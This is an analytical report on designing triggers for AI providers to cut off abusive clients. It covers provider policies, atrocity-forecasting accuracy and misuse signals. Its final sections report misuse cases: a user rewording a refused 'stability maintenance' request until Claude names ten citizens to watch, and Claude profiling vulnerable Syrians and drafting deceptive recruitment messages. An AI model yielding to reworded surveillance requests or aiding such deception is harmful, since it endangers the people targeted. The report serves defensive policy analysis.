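# When should an AI provider cut off a client? Designing triggers that turn warning signs of abuse into action

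## What is a trigger for restricting access, and what rules do AI providers have now?

A security ministry pays for access to an AI model, and for a year its staff use it to translate documents and summarise reports. Then they start asking it to match phone location records against a list of names, including those of several journalists and organisers of recent protests. An employee of the AI provider sees the requests and has to decide what, if anything, to do.

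A provider is a company that supplies AI models or the cloud services on which AI runs. Client abuse is a customer's use of those services to commit or prepare serious human rights violations, such as mass surveillance of civilians or mass killing. A provider can fairly easily forbid client abuse in a contract, but it is harder to know what to do when a customer, perhaps a government, seems to be doing it anyway, the evidence is partial and the contract is worth a lot of money. The provider can leave that decision to whoever is in charge at the time, or it can write a trigger. A trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that requires the provider to take a specific action by a deadline when it has specified evidence of abuse.

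### From indicator to restriction

The ministry's location-matching requests are an indicator, meaning an observable fact that makes abuse more likely. Other indicators would be a coup in the ministry's country or a request that the provider remove the step where an officer must enter a warrant number. An indicator alone proves little, since police looking for a kidnapper also match phone records against names.

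A warning is a message, sent to someone who can act, that the indicators point to likely or present abuse. The employee gives a warning when she reports the requests to the person who can suspend accounts, but not when she mentions them to a colleague over lunch. A restriction is any limit on access, from closer review of one account to cutting off a whole country.

A trigger is a rule that ties a warning sign of abuse to a restriction on the client's access. Under a hypothetical trigger, a provider suspends a state customer within 72 hours if two reviewers independently judge it more likely than not that the customer is tracking people for their politics. "More likely than not" is the threshold, the probability or strength of evidence at which the trigger fires. If "suspends" were changed to "may suspend", the rule would only permit suspension, and the provider could do nothing on the same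 evidence without breaking it.

Some rules concern a customer and others a country. Much of the evidence for a customer rule is in the provider's own records, and the restriction affects one account holder. A country rule relies mostly on outside evidence, such as a coup, a war or a wave of arrests, and the restriction affects everyone there, including the journalists on the ministry's list if they use the same model. A provider can also combine the two. For example, a coup might oblige it to review the security ministry's account that week but leave access unchanged for everyone else in the country.

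### How many alarms are real

Any threshold will produce some false alarms, and when abuse is rare, most alarms will be false. An example with invented figures shows why.

Suppose a provider monitors 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are abusive. The base rate, which is the share of monitored accounts that are abusive before the provider considers any warning, is 0.01%. The provider's detector has a sensitivity of 95%, so it catches 95 of every 100 abusive accounts. Its specificity is 99.9%, so it correctly leaves alone 999 of every 1,000 harmless accounts.

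| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive accounts | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless accounts | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| All accounts | about 1,095 | about 998,905 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of alarms that turn out to be real cases. Here it is 95 out of about 1,095, or roughly 9%. In general:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

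The second term in the denominator is the false alarms, which are numerous because a small error rate applies to a very large number of harmless accounts. Making the detector more sensitive therefore hardly helps, and precision is still about 9% even with a sensitivity of 100%. Raising specificity to 99.99% cuts false alarms to about 100, which raises precision to about 49%.

The provider can also search a smaller group of accounts. Suppose 50 of the 100 abusive accounts are among 10,000 accounts held by police forces and security ministries. If the provider runs the original detector only on those 10,000, it flags about 57 accounts, of which 47 or 48 are abusive, for a precision of about 83%. However, this search misses the 50 abusive accounts outside that group.

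An alarm with a precision of 9% is still useful. A flagged account is about 870 times as likely to be abusive as one picked at random, and a team of reviewers can read through 1,095 accounts. But closing all 1,095 because of the flag alone would cut off about 1,000 customers who have done nothing wrong. The threshold therefore depends on the restriction it sets off, and a trigger is incomplete unless it specifies both.

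### Lists of countries

Providers' written rules started out mainly as lists of forbidden uses. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) collected the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Only seven policies named surveillance, while 26 named disinformation. The surveillance count may be slightly low, because Klyman counted a category only where the wording was nearly identical, and a developer might have covered tracking under privacy, which 21 policies named. He also found that developers alone decide what counts as acceptable use and rarely disclose how they enforce their policies.

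The rules Anthropic and OpenAI had in force in 2026 are more elaborate. The simplest is a list of supported locations. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (November 2026 version) bind every business customer to a Supported Regions Policy. Anthropic's public list for its Claude models, *Where can I access Claude?*, had more than 170 locations in April 2026. It did not include Myanmar, Sudan, South Sudan, Ethiopia, Mali or Yemen.

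Anthropic's list comes without reasons or criteria. The six missing countries have all had recent war or military rule, but atrocity risk is a doubtful explanation for their absence. The list included Burkina Faso and Niger, where soldiers seized power in 2022 and 2023, as they had in neighbouring Mali. OpenAI's list for developers included all six in June 2026, also without reasons, and OpenAI warned that it might block or suspend accounts used from places not on the list. Neither company listed China, Russia or Iran.

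A fixed list is easy to apply and leaves little to argue about, but it changes only when somebody edits it. If the government of a listed country starts abusing its own citizens, neither list requires anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI to review that country's entry, and outsiders can't tell which facts would lead the companies to remove it.

### Who owns the customer

Firms in unlisted countries got around the restrictions by opening subsidiaries in listed ones. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* prohibited this in September 2025, barring any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported jurisdiction, wherever it operates. That includes entities more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. Control is the broader test, so a firm with a 40% Chinese shareholder could still be barred. Nicholas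 Cook, a lawyer in the field, called it the first formal public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company, in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*.

Anthropic explained that companies under authoritarian control can face legal demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they find such demands hard to resist wherever they are. It said these companies might also use Claude to build applications for hostile militaries, or train rival models on Claude's outputs, a technique called distillation.

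Anthropic designed its ownership test to guard against state control and technology transfer, and the test is a crude way to detect client abuse. It shuts out a Chinese-owned recipe app in Singapore but lets through the security ministry of any supported country, since no foreign company owns a ministry. Nobody should therefore count the test as protection for the people on the ministry's list.

The test has also been difficult to enforce. In July 2026 the Financial Times found that companies were getting around it in several ways, according to The Free Press Journal. The fintech company Ant reportedly gave employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions that they accessed through virtual private networks. Other firms used foreign subsidiaries and cloud platforms, including Microsoft's Azure.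 Anthropic's countermeasures include checking the time zones of users' computers and targeting services that relay requests through overseas accounts.

OpenAI and Google apply no such test. The same month, the Financial Times reported that both companies were supplying AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and both confirmed it, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms that it accuses of ties to the Chinese military. The sales were legal because US export controls apply to named entities and places, and Singapore is not a restricted place. Being on the 1260H list only keeps companies from getting US defence contracts, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD as aiding* (2026). Alibaba is challenging its listing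 in court.

OpenAI said in its defence that it blocks direct access from mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, provided it can monitor how they use its models and hold them to its safeguards. The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026) also reported OpenAI's view that nationality alone should not decide whether a customer gets access. Google pointed to its usage policies, which forbid distillation, and conceded that geographic limits do little against a determined user.

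OpenAI's position has some merit, because a rule about conduct can in principle catch an abusive customer of any nationality and spare a harmless one. But the rule works only if the provider monitors use and acts on what it finds. OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups* notes that, after the Financial Times got in touch, OpenAI disclosed that it had suspended Alibaba-affiliated users the month before for suspected distillation. In this case, then, OpenAI spotted a pattern of use, attributed it to a corporate group and cut off access. Distillation, though, harms OpenAI itself, so the suspension doesn't show how quickly the company would act to protect people who aren't its customers. A listing for military ties is also no evidence that Alibaba, Baidu or Tencent was abusing anyone through these accounts.

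### What the customer does

Rules about use come closest to the ministry's case. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, forbids customers from tracking people without consent by monitoring their location, communications or associations. The ban also covers analysing data collected earlier, which is what the ministry's staff were asking for. Customers also may not use Claude for predictive policing, for choosing whom to investigate or arrest, for identifying content that a government wants censored, or for building surveillance tools for any of the prohibited purposes. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the 2026 changes clarify older rules, and some draw on patterns of surveillance misuse that the company had observed over the previous year. Evidence of abuse therefore does influence the rules, but on a yearly cycle.

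The consequences of a breach are discretionary throughout. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it "may" warn the customer, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access. The commercial terms fill in the mechanics:

- A customer must cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify its identity and its use of the services.
- Anthropic may suspend access once it reasonably believes that the customer is violating the Usage Policy. It need only make reasonable efforts to give written notice, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses.
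- Ending the contract takes longer. Anthropic has to give 30 days' notice, and where the ground is a material breach the customer can use those days to put things right. It can terminate at once only if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits the service.
- A delay in using any of these rights doesn't forfeit them.

On these terms the company could suspend the ministry the same afternoon or wait a year, with little contractual risk either way. The contract contains nearly everything a trigger needs: a defined breach, a standard of evidence ("reasonably believes"), a way to ask questions, and a way to restrict access quickly. It lacks only an obligation to act and a deadline for doing so.

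Law can require providers to act, though not always to the benefit of the people under surveillance. According to Klyman's 2024 comparison, neither the EU's AI Act nor the voluntary commitments that US companies had made to their government required developers to enforce their use policies. China's 2023 measures on generative AI did require providers to act against users' illegal activities by warning them, limiting functions or suspending service. Chinese guidance from February 2024 listed subverting state power among the risks that developers must prohibit. Under such a duty, the provider might well have to cut off the protest organisers.

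Anthropic's Usage Policy allows contracts with certain government customers that adapt its restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers, if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate. According to Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, as of December 2025, carefully selected agencies could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, but the bans on domestic surveillance, censorship, weapons design and disinformation still applied. The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower tier on the company's own risk scale. Anthropic has said in its dispute with the Pentagon that their contracts never included mass domestic surveillance.

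Anthropic decides which agencies qualify by weighing the suitability of its models for the task, the agency's legal authorities, its willingness to keep talking with the company, the safeguards against misuse, and the degree of independent and democratic oversight. These criteria are sensible, but most of the conditions they cover can deteriorate. A new government can dismiss the inspectors or stop communicating with the provider. Anthropic's public description covers only the decision to admit an agency, not any reassessment when oversight weakens. Individual contracts may provide for reassessment, but outsiders generally can't read them.

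In *OpenAI Principles for National Security Partnerships*, a five-page document from 2026, OpenAI says it will not support mass domestic surveillance, which it defines as surveillance by a government of its own population or of other people within its jurisdiction. It also rules out high-stakes decisions, including decisions to use force, without appropriate human judgment and accountability. Uses that evade legal obligations or oversight are ruled out too, including any use that facilitates genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. OpenAI does not exclude intelligence work, military operations or targeting outright, but it gives closer scrutiny to systems that automate much of targeting.

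Whether the surveillance ban covers the security ministry depends on which part of it applies. One part bans "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection and monitoring, but a compliant legislature can authorise the ministry to do both. Another part bans retaliation against people for the lawful exercise of rights. That fits journalists well, but it covers protest organisers only while protest is lawful, and the same legislature can change that.

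OpenAI's eligibility test is more openly political than Anthropic's. The company expects to work with the United States and prioritize key allies, but alliance is "not enough on its own", so it also considers democratic governance, human rights, oversight and the risks of the particular deployment. It leaves hard choices about force and privacy to governments, as long as they are accountable to their publics and act within the rule of law. If a partner later shows "sustained or systemic misalignment", OpenAI may narrow, suspend or end the partnership, or reassess the partner's eligibility.

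Of all these rules, that sentence comes closest to a trigger for a state customer whose conduct declines, but it still falls short. OpenAI names no indicators of misalignment, sets no level of proof and gives no deadline, and it again uses the word "may", which leaves action optional. "Sustained or systemic" also seems to set a high bar. One grave incident is arguably neither, although OpenAI could refuse that particular use under its other principles. OpenAI expects the gaps to fill over time as its documented decisions form a body of "case law". That could work, but courts publish their precedents, whereas OpenAI promises only to share its own within the company, as far as legal and security obligations allow.

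The document also raises a practical difficulty for any trigger. OpenAI accepts that its view of how a customer uses its models "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive environments. It wants government oversight officials to monitor high-risk deployments, with audit logs, misuse classifiers or AI-based tools added where the risk warrants them. This is reasonable in a country with independent inspectors, but in the ministry's country the inspectors may answer to the minister. Under such limits, the employee who noticed the location requests might never have seen them.

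## How well can mass atrocities be forecast?

A provider that can't see how a security ministry uses its model can still consider conditions in the ministry's country. If researchers could predict which countries were heading for mass killing, the provider could base a trigger on their forecasts. Political scientists have worked on such forecasts since the 1990s, and several have checked how often the forecasts were right.

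### The Early Warning Project's model

The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College run the Early Warning Project, which has ranked countries by their risk of mass killing every year since 2014. Its report *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) defines a mass killing as the deliberate killing of at least 1,000 civilians within a year by armed groups (soldiers, militias or rebels) in the same country, who target the civilians as members of a particular group. The project forecasts mass killing instead of genocide partly because a statistical model can learn little from the very small number of past genocides, as it explains in *Why We Assess Risks of Mass Killing Rather Than Genocide*.

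The Early Warning Project's *Methodology* describes how the project forecasts mass killings. The researchers list past mass killings by governments since 1960 and by other armed groups since 1989. For each of about 160 countries, they collect some 30 risk factors from public sources, including population, infant mortality, recent coup attempts, battle deaths and whether leaders approve of political killings. They train several algorithms on the older data, test them on later years, and keep one that forecasts well and is fairly easy to interpret. They then use it with the latest data to estimate the percentage chance that a new mass killing will start in each country in the next two calendar years.

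Until 2017 the project forecast only one year ahead. A two-year window gives governments more time to act. It also contains more onsets (starts of new episodes), which makes the statistical problem a little easier.

The algorithm they chose is a logistic regression. It gives each risk factor a weight, multiplies the weight by the country's value for that factor and adds up the results. The total can be any number, so the regression converts it into a probability $p$ between 0 and 1:

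$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k$$

The $x$ terms are the country's values, the $\beta$ terms are the weights, and $\beta_0$ is a constant. In an invented example, a total of −4 corresponds to a probability of 1.8%. If a coup adds 1 to the total, the probability rises to 4.7%, and a second factor worth 1 raises it to 11.9%. A coup therefore adds more percentage points in a country that already has several risk factors than in one that has none.

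With this many factors and so few mass killings, an ordinary regression would pick up coincidences and treat them as patterns, a fault called overfitting. Elastic net regularisation reduces the problem by penalising large weights. The computer looks for the weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

$$-\ln L(\beta) + \lambda\left[\alpha\sum_j|\beta_j| + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_j\beta_j^2\right]$$

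$L$ is the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to what happened. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\alpha$ sets the mix between its two parts. The penalty on absolute values pushes the weights of weak factors to exactly zero, which drops those factors from the model. The penalty on squares shrinks the remaining weights and spreads them over factors that tend to move together, such as censorship and repression of civil society. A factor keeps a large weight only if that weight improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty.

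The weights reflect correlations, and some of them would be odd grounds for restricting anyone's access to AI. A large population raises a country's score, because populous countries have had more mass killings, and being in the Americas lowers it. A provider that set access by this score would be penalising people partly for living in a populous country.

### What the latest ranking looks like

The Early Warning Project released its current results in December 2025, according to its *Summary Handout* (2025). Its *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* ranks Myanmar first for 2025–26, followed by Chad, Sudan, India and Burkina Faso. The Wire, an Indian news site, reported that India's estimated risk is 7.5%, the highest for any country without a mass killing already under way.

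In the previous edition, the average country had a two-year risk of 1.6%, and only four of 168 countries were above 10%. India's figure is several times that average, but it still implies a 92.5% chance that no new mass killing will begin there by the end of 2026. An estimate like that might justify watching government accounts more closely, but it would be a weak reason to cut off a country of well over a billion people.

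AI companies' published lists of supported countries match this ranking only loosely. Of the six war-torn or military-ruled countries missing from Anthropic's list in April 2026, five are in the project's top 30. But Burkina Faso and Niger, which were on the list, rank 5th and 11th.

The sixth missing country, South Sudan, shows how unstable a rank can be. It jumped from 86th to 18th between the 2023–24 and 2024–25 editions, although the data on its risk factors had hardly changed. The Early Warning Project attributed the jump to minor changes in its model, and a year later South Sudan was outside the top 30 again. A trigger tied to the top 30 would have fired for South Sudan in December 2024 mainly because the model had changed.

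### How often the model is right

The Early Warning Project's *Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model* reports the fullest public test of the model. Vincent Bauer, a data consultant to the project, generated the forecasts that its 2020 model would have made for every year from 1994. He compared these 4,169 estimates, each for one country in one year, with the 33 mass killings that began in the same period. The analysis dates from 2020, and the project says updated results are forthcoming.

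| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average risk score before an onset | 8% |
| Average risk score otherwise | 3% |
| Onsets in countries on the top-30 list | 21 of 33 (64%) |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.85 |
| Sensitivity if a score of 4% counts as an alarm | 71% |
| Precision at the same cut-off | about 5% |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of real cases caught against the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged at every possible cut-off. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen case that led to a mass killing scored higher than a randomly chosen case that didn't. Guessing would give an area of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.

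If a model scores 0.85 and one country out of 160 is heading for a mass killing, the model will typically rank about 24 other countries as higher risk. This measure tends to represent rare-event models poorly, according to Zapata's *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention* (2021), a report on a seminar that the Holocaust museum held that year for forecasters and others.

Precision is the more useful number for anyone writing a trigger. At the 4% cut-off, the model's precision was about 5%, or roughly twenty false alarms for every onset it caught, and Bauer found no cut-off at which real alarms outnumbered false ones. The test period had 33 onsets in about 26 years, or about 2.5 every two years on average. A list of 30 countries that catches 64% of those onsets will therefore contain about 1.6 countries where a mass killing begins, or about 5% of the list.

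Some of those false alarms were more reasonable than they sound. Sierra Leone's estimated risk stayed above 10% from 1994 to 2003 and peaked at 25%, and no new mass killing began. But even at 25%, the model's most likely outcome was no new mass killing. The test also counts a forecast that comes a year early as a mistake. If a warning leads somebody to prevent a massacre, that counts as a false alarm too. Participants in the 2021 seminar asked how far forecasting methods could detect such successes, and it's hard to see how this one would.

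Revised data may also make the model look better than it is. The groups that supply data on democracy and repression sometimes change old figures, and a researcher who knows that a massacre followed may rate the country worse. Zapata reports that initial research suggested revisions were more common for countries that had suffered mass violence. The Early Warning Project tries to avoid data with this weakness, but probably can't avoid it altogether.

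In three of the 12 cases that the top-30 list missed (Somalia in 2007, Syria in 2011 and Syria in 2012), the model produced no forecast because data were missing. Data gaps are likely where a state is collapsing or keeping observers out, so a provider that used these scores would need a rule for countries without a score. If it treated a missing score as "no alarm", it would have overlooked Syria just as the killing there began.

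### Why false alarms outnumber real cases

Mass killing is rare, so false alarms far outnumber real ones, as they did among the provider's million accounts, and a much better model would remove only part of the problem. In *Making a Case for (Imperfect) Statistical Modeling* (2011), the political scientist Jay Ulfelder imagined a world of 150 countries in which civil war breaks out in five each year. He then supposed that a model correctly labels 80% of the countries where war breaks out as high risk and 80% of the peaceful ones as low risk, which he considered the state of the art for forecasting political instability at the time.

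| | 80% accuracy | 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with an onset that the model flags | 4 of 5 | about 5 of 5 |
| Peaceful countries that it flags | 29 of 145 | about 7 of 145 |
| All flagged countries | 33 | 12 |
| Precision | 12% | 42% |

Ulfelder didn't expect to see 95% accuracy in his lifetime. Progress in AI may make it possible sooner than he thought, but even then most of the 12 flagged countries would stay at peace, and nobody could tell beforehand which five would not. Raising the cut-off for flagging a country would shorten the list but miss more wars.

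Mass killings are rarer than the civil wars in his example. If the same calculation is done with two onsets among 160 countries, an 80% accurate model would flag about 33 countries, and an average of about 1.6 of those flags would be correct. Its precision would be 5%, the same as the Early Warning Project's. At 95% accuracy, precision would rise to about 19%, so about four out of five alarms would still be false.

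Ulfelder nonetheless argued for using the forecasts, because picking countries by expert judgment would probably be even less accurate, and waiting until the killing starts makes sense only if prevention is useless or very expensive. As with the flagged accounts earlier, this supports a provider taking a small step, such as reviewing government accounts in the 33 countries, but not closing them all. Choosing a threshold in between means weighing the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm.

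### From Harff's model to monthly forecasts

Forecasters can improve precision by looking only at countries that are already in serious trouble, as an influential early model did. In 1998, after President Clinton called for early warning of genocide, the Central Intelligence Agency commissioned a study from Barbara Harff, a political scientist at the US Naval Academy. She worked with the State Failure Task Force (later the Political Instability Task Force), a research group that US policymakers had set up in 1994.

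Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, examined 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Of these, 35 led to genocide or to "politicide", the destruction of a group for its politics. Six factors distinguished them:

- a lot of political upheaval in the previous 15 years
- an earlier genocide or politicide
- a ruling elite with an ideology that excludes some groups
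- autocratic government
- an elite drawn from an ethnic minority
- little foreign trade

Harff estimated that a country in crisis with none of these factors had about a 3% chance of genocide or politicide, and one with all six had a 90% chance. Only Iraq had all six in 2001.

Harff's model classified 74% of the crises correctly. It flagged 26 of the 35 that led to genocide or politicide and 25 of the 91 that did not, so about half of its warnings were correct. That is ten times the precision of the Early Warning Project's model, although Harff's was no better at distinguishing dangerous cases from harmless ones. Its precision was higher because of the base rate. In her sample, 28% of the crises ended in genocide or politicide, while only about 1% of countries see a new mass killing in a given year.

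Nobody could have used Harff's model to make those forecasts at the time. Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned?*, pointed out that Harff had used data on the genocide cases from one year before the killing, and an analyst in the middle of a crisis doesn't know which year that is. Harff had also taken only one observation from each crisis without genocide, so the model never had to distinguish the year before a genocide from an earlier, quieter year of the same crisis. Fewer than 3.5% of all crisis years came just before a genocide, so anyone who read the model's output as the risk for the coming year would predict about eight times too many genocides.

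Hazlett then re-estimated the model with data from the year before each crisis began, which an analyst would have when making a forecast. The model performed about as well overall, but earlier genocide and minority rule no longer helped to predict the outcome. He also found that the factors that predict whether a crisis will turn genocidal differ from those that predict when. This matters for a trigger with a deadline, which depends on the timing as much as on the outcome.

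Ulfelder recounts that the Task Force later funded a project, led by the political scientist Benjamin Valentino, that widened the target from genocide to mass killing. The Early Warning Project's first rankings, from 2014 to 2016, averaged three models, one of which drew on the work of Harff and the Task Force. The current regression replaced all three. Most of the forecasters at the 2021 seminar said they hadn't found complex models significantly more accurate for this kind of task.

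All the accuracy figures so far come from applying a model to the past. Researchers much less often publish a forecast and later check it against events. *Genocide Forecasting* (Goldsmith and Butcher, 2017) does this for the Atrocity Forecasting Project's list of the 15 countries, out of 142, most at risk of genocide or politicide in 2011–15. It compares the list with three records: the Task Force's data, official warnings from the United Nations, and the classifications of Genocide Watch, a campaign group. Depending on the record, the list included between 33% and 50% of the onsets and correctly left off about 90% of the countries without one. By Genocide Watch's classifications, it had four hits, five misses and 11 false alarms.

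Four right out of 15 is a much better ratio than one in twenty, though a five-year window gives forecasts more time to come true. The forecasts were also not made entirely in advance. The project used data only up to 2010, but it published the list in August 2012, after war had broken out in Libya and Syria, two of the four cases that Goldsmith and Butcher regard as its most accurate forecasts. The Central African Republic is a more convincing success. The model put it at the top of the list, while the International Crisis Group, a conflict-analysis organisation, expressed serious concern only after a coup in 2013.

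The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University now also produce monthly forecasts, up to three years ahead, using a machine-learning system called VIEWS (the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System). In early 2022 it forecast only whether at least 25 people would die in a country's conflicts in a given month. Håvard Hegre, who leads the VIEWS team, argued in Zapata, Abdulshafi and colleagues' *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention* (2022) that forecasters should predict the number of deaths instead. He noted that a cut-off of 1,000 deaths a year would have included the fighting in Ethiopia's Tigray region in 2020 but excluded Mali and Burkina Faso, though it's doubtful that those conflicts were fundamentally different.

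VIEWS now estimates deaths, and for 2026 it projected 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine, 7,700 in Israel and the Palestinian territories and 4,300 in Sudan, according to PRIO (2025). It had correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. That record is respectable, but wars tend to continue, so countries such as Ukraine were easy to predict. A provider would learn more from sudden changes in the projections, such as Sudan's, which more than doubled in one month in late 2025. However, the projections cover only deaths in fighting that involves a state, and a government can massacre unarmed people with very little fighting.

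### Forecasts by people and by AI

Unlike a model that uses yearly data, people can take account of a coup on the day it happens. The Early Warning Project has tried to use this advantage through its Public Opinion Pool, which combines many people's estimates of the risk of mass killing in more than a dozen countries. But Ulfelder cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock as evidence that individual experts' judgments about international politics are unreliable and that even simple statistical models usually do better.

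AI systems can now make such judgments too, and Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares them with professional forecasters. The AI systems' clearest advantage is speed. An AI provider could have its own models re-estimate the risk in every country each morning, which would be impractical for a team of professionals. However, the same arithmetic would apply to those estimates as to Ulfelder's, and with only one or two new mass killings a year worldwide, the provider would have to track the estimates' accuracy for many years before it knew how far to trust them.

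### What the scores leave out

Even a perfect forecast of new mass killings would leave out those already under way, which a provider also needs to know about. The Early Warning Project scores only new episodes because it wants to draw attention to places that aren't already in the news. Myanmar's risk of 10.1% in the 2024–25 edition was the chance that a new group of killers would emerge or that existing killers would target a new group of civilians. It did not cover the three mass killings that the government was already carrying out. When South Sudan ranked 86th, the project considered two mass killings there to have been going on since 2013. A provider that took the low rank as a sign of safety would have been badly wrong, so any trigger based on these scores also needs the project's separate list of continuing episodes.

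The definition also generally excludes killing across borders. Russia's current rank of 22nd reflects the risk of mass killing inside Russia, and doesn't count its army's deliberate killing of civilians in Ukraine. The definition also leaves out civilians killed by the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen and in the war between Israel and Hamas. The Early Warning Project says it excludes such killings because it can forecast killing within a country more reliably, and that the exclusion implies no moral judgment. But a provider that serves an army also has to consider the people that army kills abroad.

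Repression that stops short of mass killing doesn't count as an outcome either. Venezuela ranked 81st in the 2024–25 edition, although United Nations investigators had found reasonable grounds in 2020 to believe that its government had committed crimes against humanity, including murder, torture and enforced disappearance. After the disputed election of July 2024, the authorities arrested more than 2,200 dissidents. The rank is defensible because the abuses hadn't included large-scale killing. At the 2021 seminar, one forecaster called for more work on atrocities away from the battlefield, such as imprisonment and forced sterilisation. Repression by the security ministry that tracks journalists by their phones wouldn't count either, since its government could use AI to jail every one of them without coming near the threshold of 1,000 deaths.

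Finally, the rankings lag behind events. Most of the underlying data come out once a year, several months after the year they describe, so someone who consults the 2025–26 ranking in December 2026 sees risks based on conditions in 2024. In 2024, security forces in Bangladesh killed hundreds of civilians while putting down mass protests. The edition published that December still gave Bangladesh a risk of 4.9%, based on data from the year before. Users can enter such changes themselves on the project's website. If they enter systematic political killings approved by the country's leaders, Bangladesh's estimated risk rises to 8%.

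That helps only if someone at the provider follows the news and is responsible for updating the number. The 1994 genocide in Rwanda lasted about 100 days, so a similar one could begin and end between two editions of the ranking.

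## What signs of abuse can an AI provider see?

A provider's own records are more current than a yearly ranking because they grow with every request a customer sends. If a security ministry starts looking for protest organisers, the evidence may reach the provider's servers the same day. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives a clearer picture of how much a provider can learn this way. It describes operations that the company banned from Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from state surveillance to a network of fake dating apps.

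### What an account reveals

Prompts and outputs are usually the best evidence of abuse, because a customer who wants useful work from a model has to explain the job. Staff at three Iranian propaganda bodies used virtual private networks (VPNs) and foreign phone numbers to hide, but repeatedly told Claude their location, employer and role. A contractor in China instructed Claude to act as a "senior emergency public opinion analyst" serving the Chinese government.

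Stated purposes are less reliable, because customers change them to suit the listener. A procurement manager in Moscow claimed to want German-made sensors for biomedical work. In the same account, Claude wrote briefings for the manager's director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

Connection, payment and usage records help investigators link accounts, though they reveal little about a client's purpose. Networks of fake accounts tend to share proxy servers, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. A steady volume of work can also suggest that an institution is behind the accounts. The Chinese contractor's system processed 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles every day, which Anthropic took as a sign of bureaucratic routine.

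Low volume doesn't show that a client is harmless. A single subscriber used Claude to build a national interception system for Mali. According to Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, individual officials or contractors can now automate work that used to take teams of analysts (Sabin, 2026, *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*). A provider that looks only for large teams or large bills will therefore overlook some of the worst customers.

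Some evidence comes from outside the provider. Anthropic found a network of fake political commentators in Kenya after OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat offenders on its own platform. In Europe, Anthropic relies on automated detection and user reports, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). User reports are unlikely to help the journalists on the ministry's list, because they have no way of knowing whether the ministry uses a model or which one it uses.

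The model's refusals are evidence too. Claude refused to produce a weekly report for a Chinese security body on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. The user reworded the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens to intercept, summon for questioning or watch closely. The refusal did not stop the user, but it left a record. A provider could send every account whose user rewords a refused surveillance request to a human reviewer, though this would include some novelists and academics.

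One existing Anthropic rule works much like a trigger, because it ties evidence to a fixed consequence. When Anthropic's systems detect signs of unauthorised resale, or of use from countries such as China, Russia and Iran, they can require the user to verify their identity, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail. But the evidence concerns who and where the user is, so the police force of a supported country would easily pass the check, whatever it used the model for.

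### How far the work had gone

Anthropic caught one surveillance product while it was still a pilot. In June 2026 it banned an account whose user was building a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf region, probably for Arabic-speaking customers in the Gulf. The user gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leanings, with a confidence rating. Anthropic connected the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company. The platform's methods matched those in an S2T brochure that journalists at Forbidden Stories had found in leaked Colombian military files and described in 2023.

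According to that investigation, S2T also offered to infiltrate private chat groups with fake accounts and then break into people's devices. Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had taken the new platform that far. The ban stopped S2T from using Claude to finish the platform, though S2T could presumably continue with another model.

A Chinese-speaking operator had already contacted people in Syria to recruit informants on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. The operator bulk-copied messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, and Claude used them to profile people who were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. Some had relatives in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China, whom Chinese security services could threaten. Over several days, Claude drafted messages to targets in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived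 and checked the deception for mistakes, while the operator offered money for information.

Claude refused several requests in that operation, including help with covert interrogation. The ban stopped the operator from using Claude for translation and analysis, but it didn't affect the tools that copied the messages, because those tools ran elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't say whether the operator recruited anyone.

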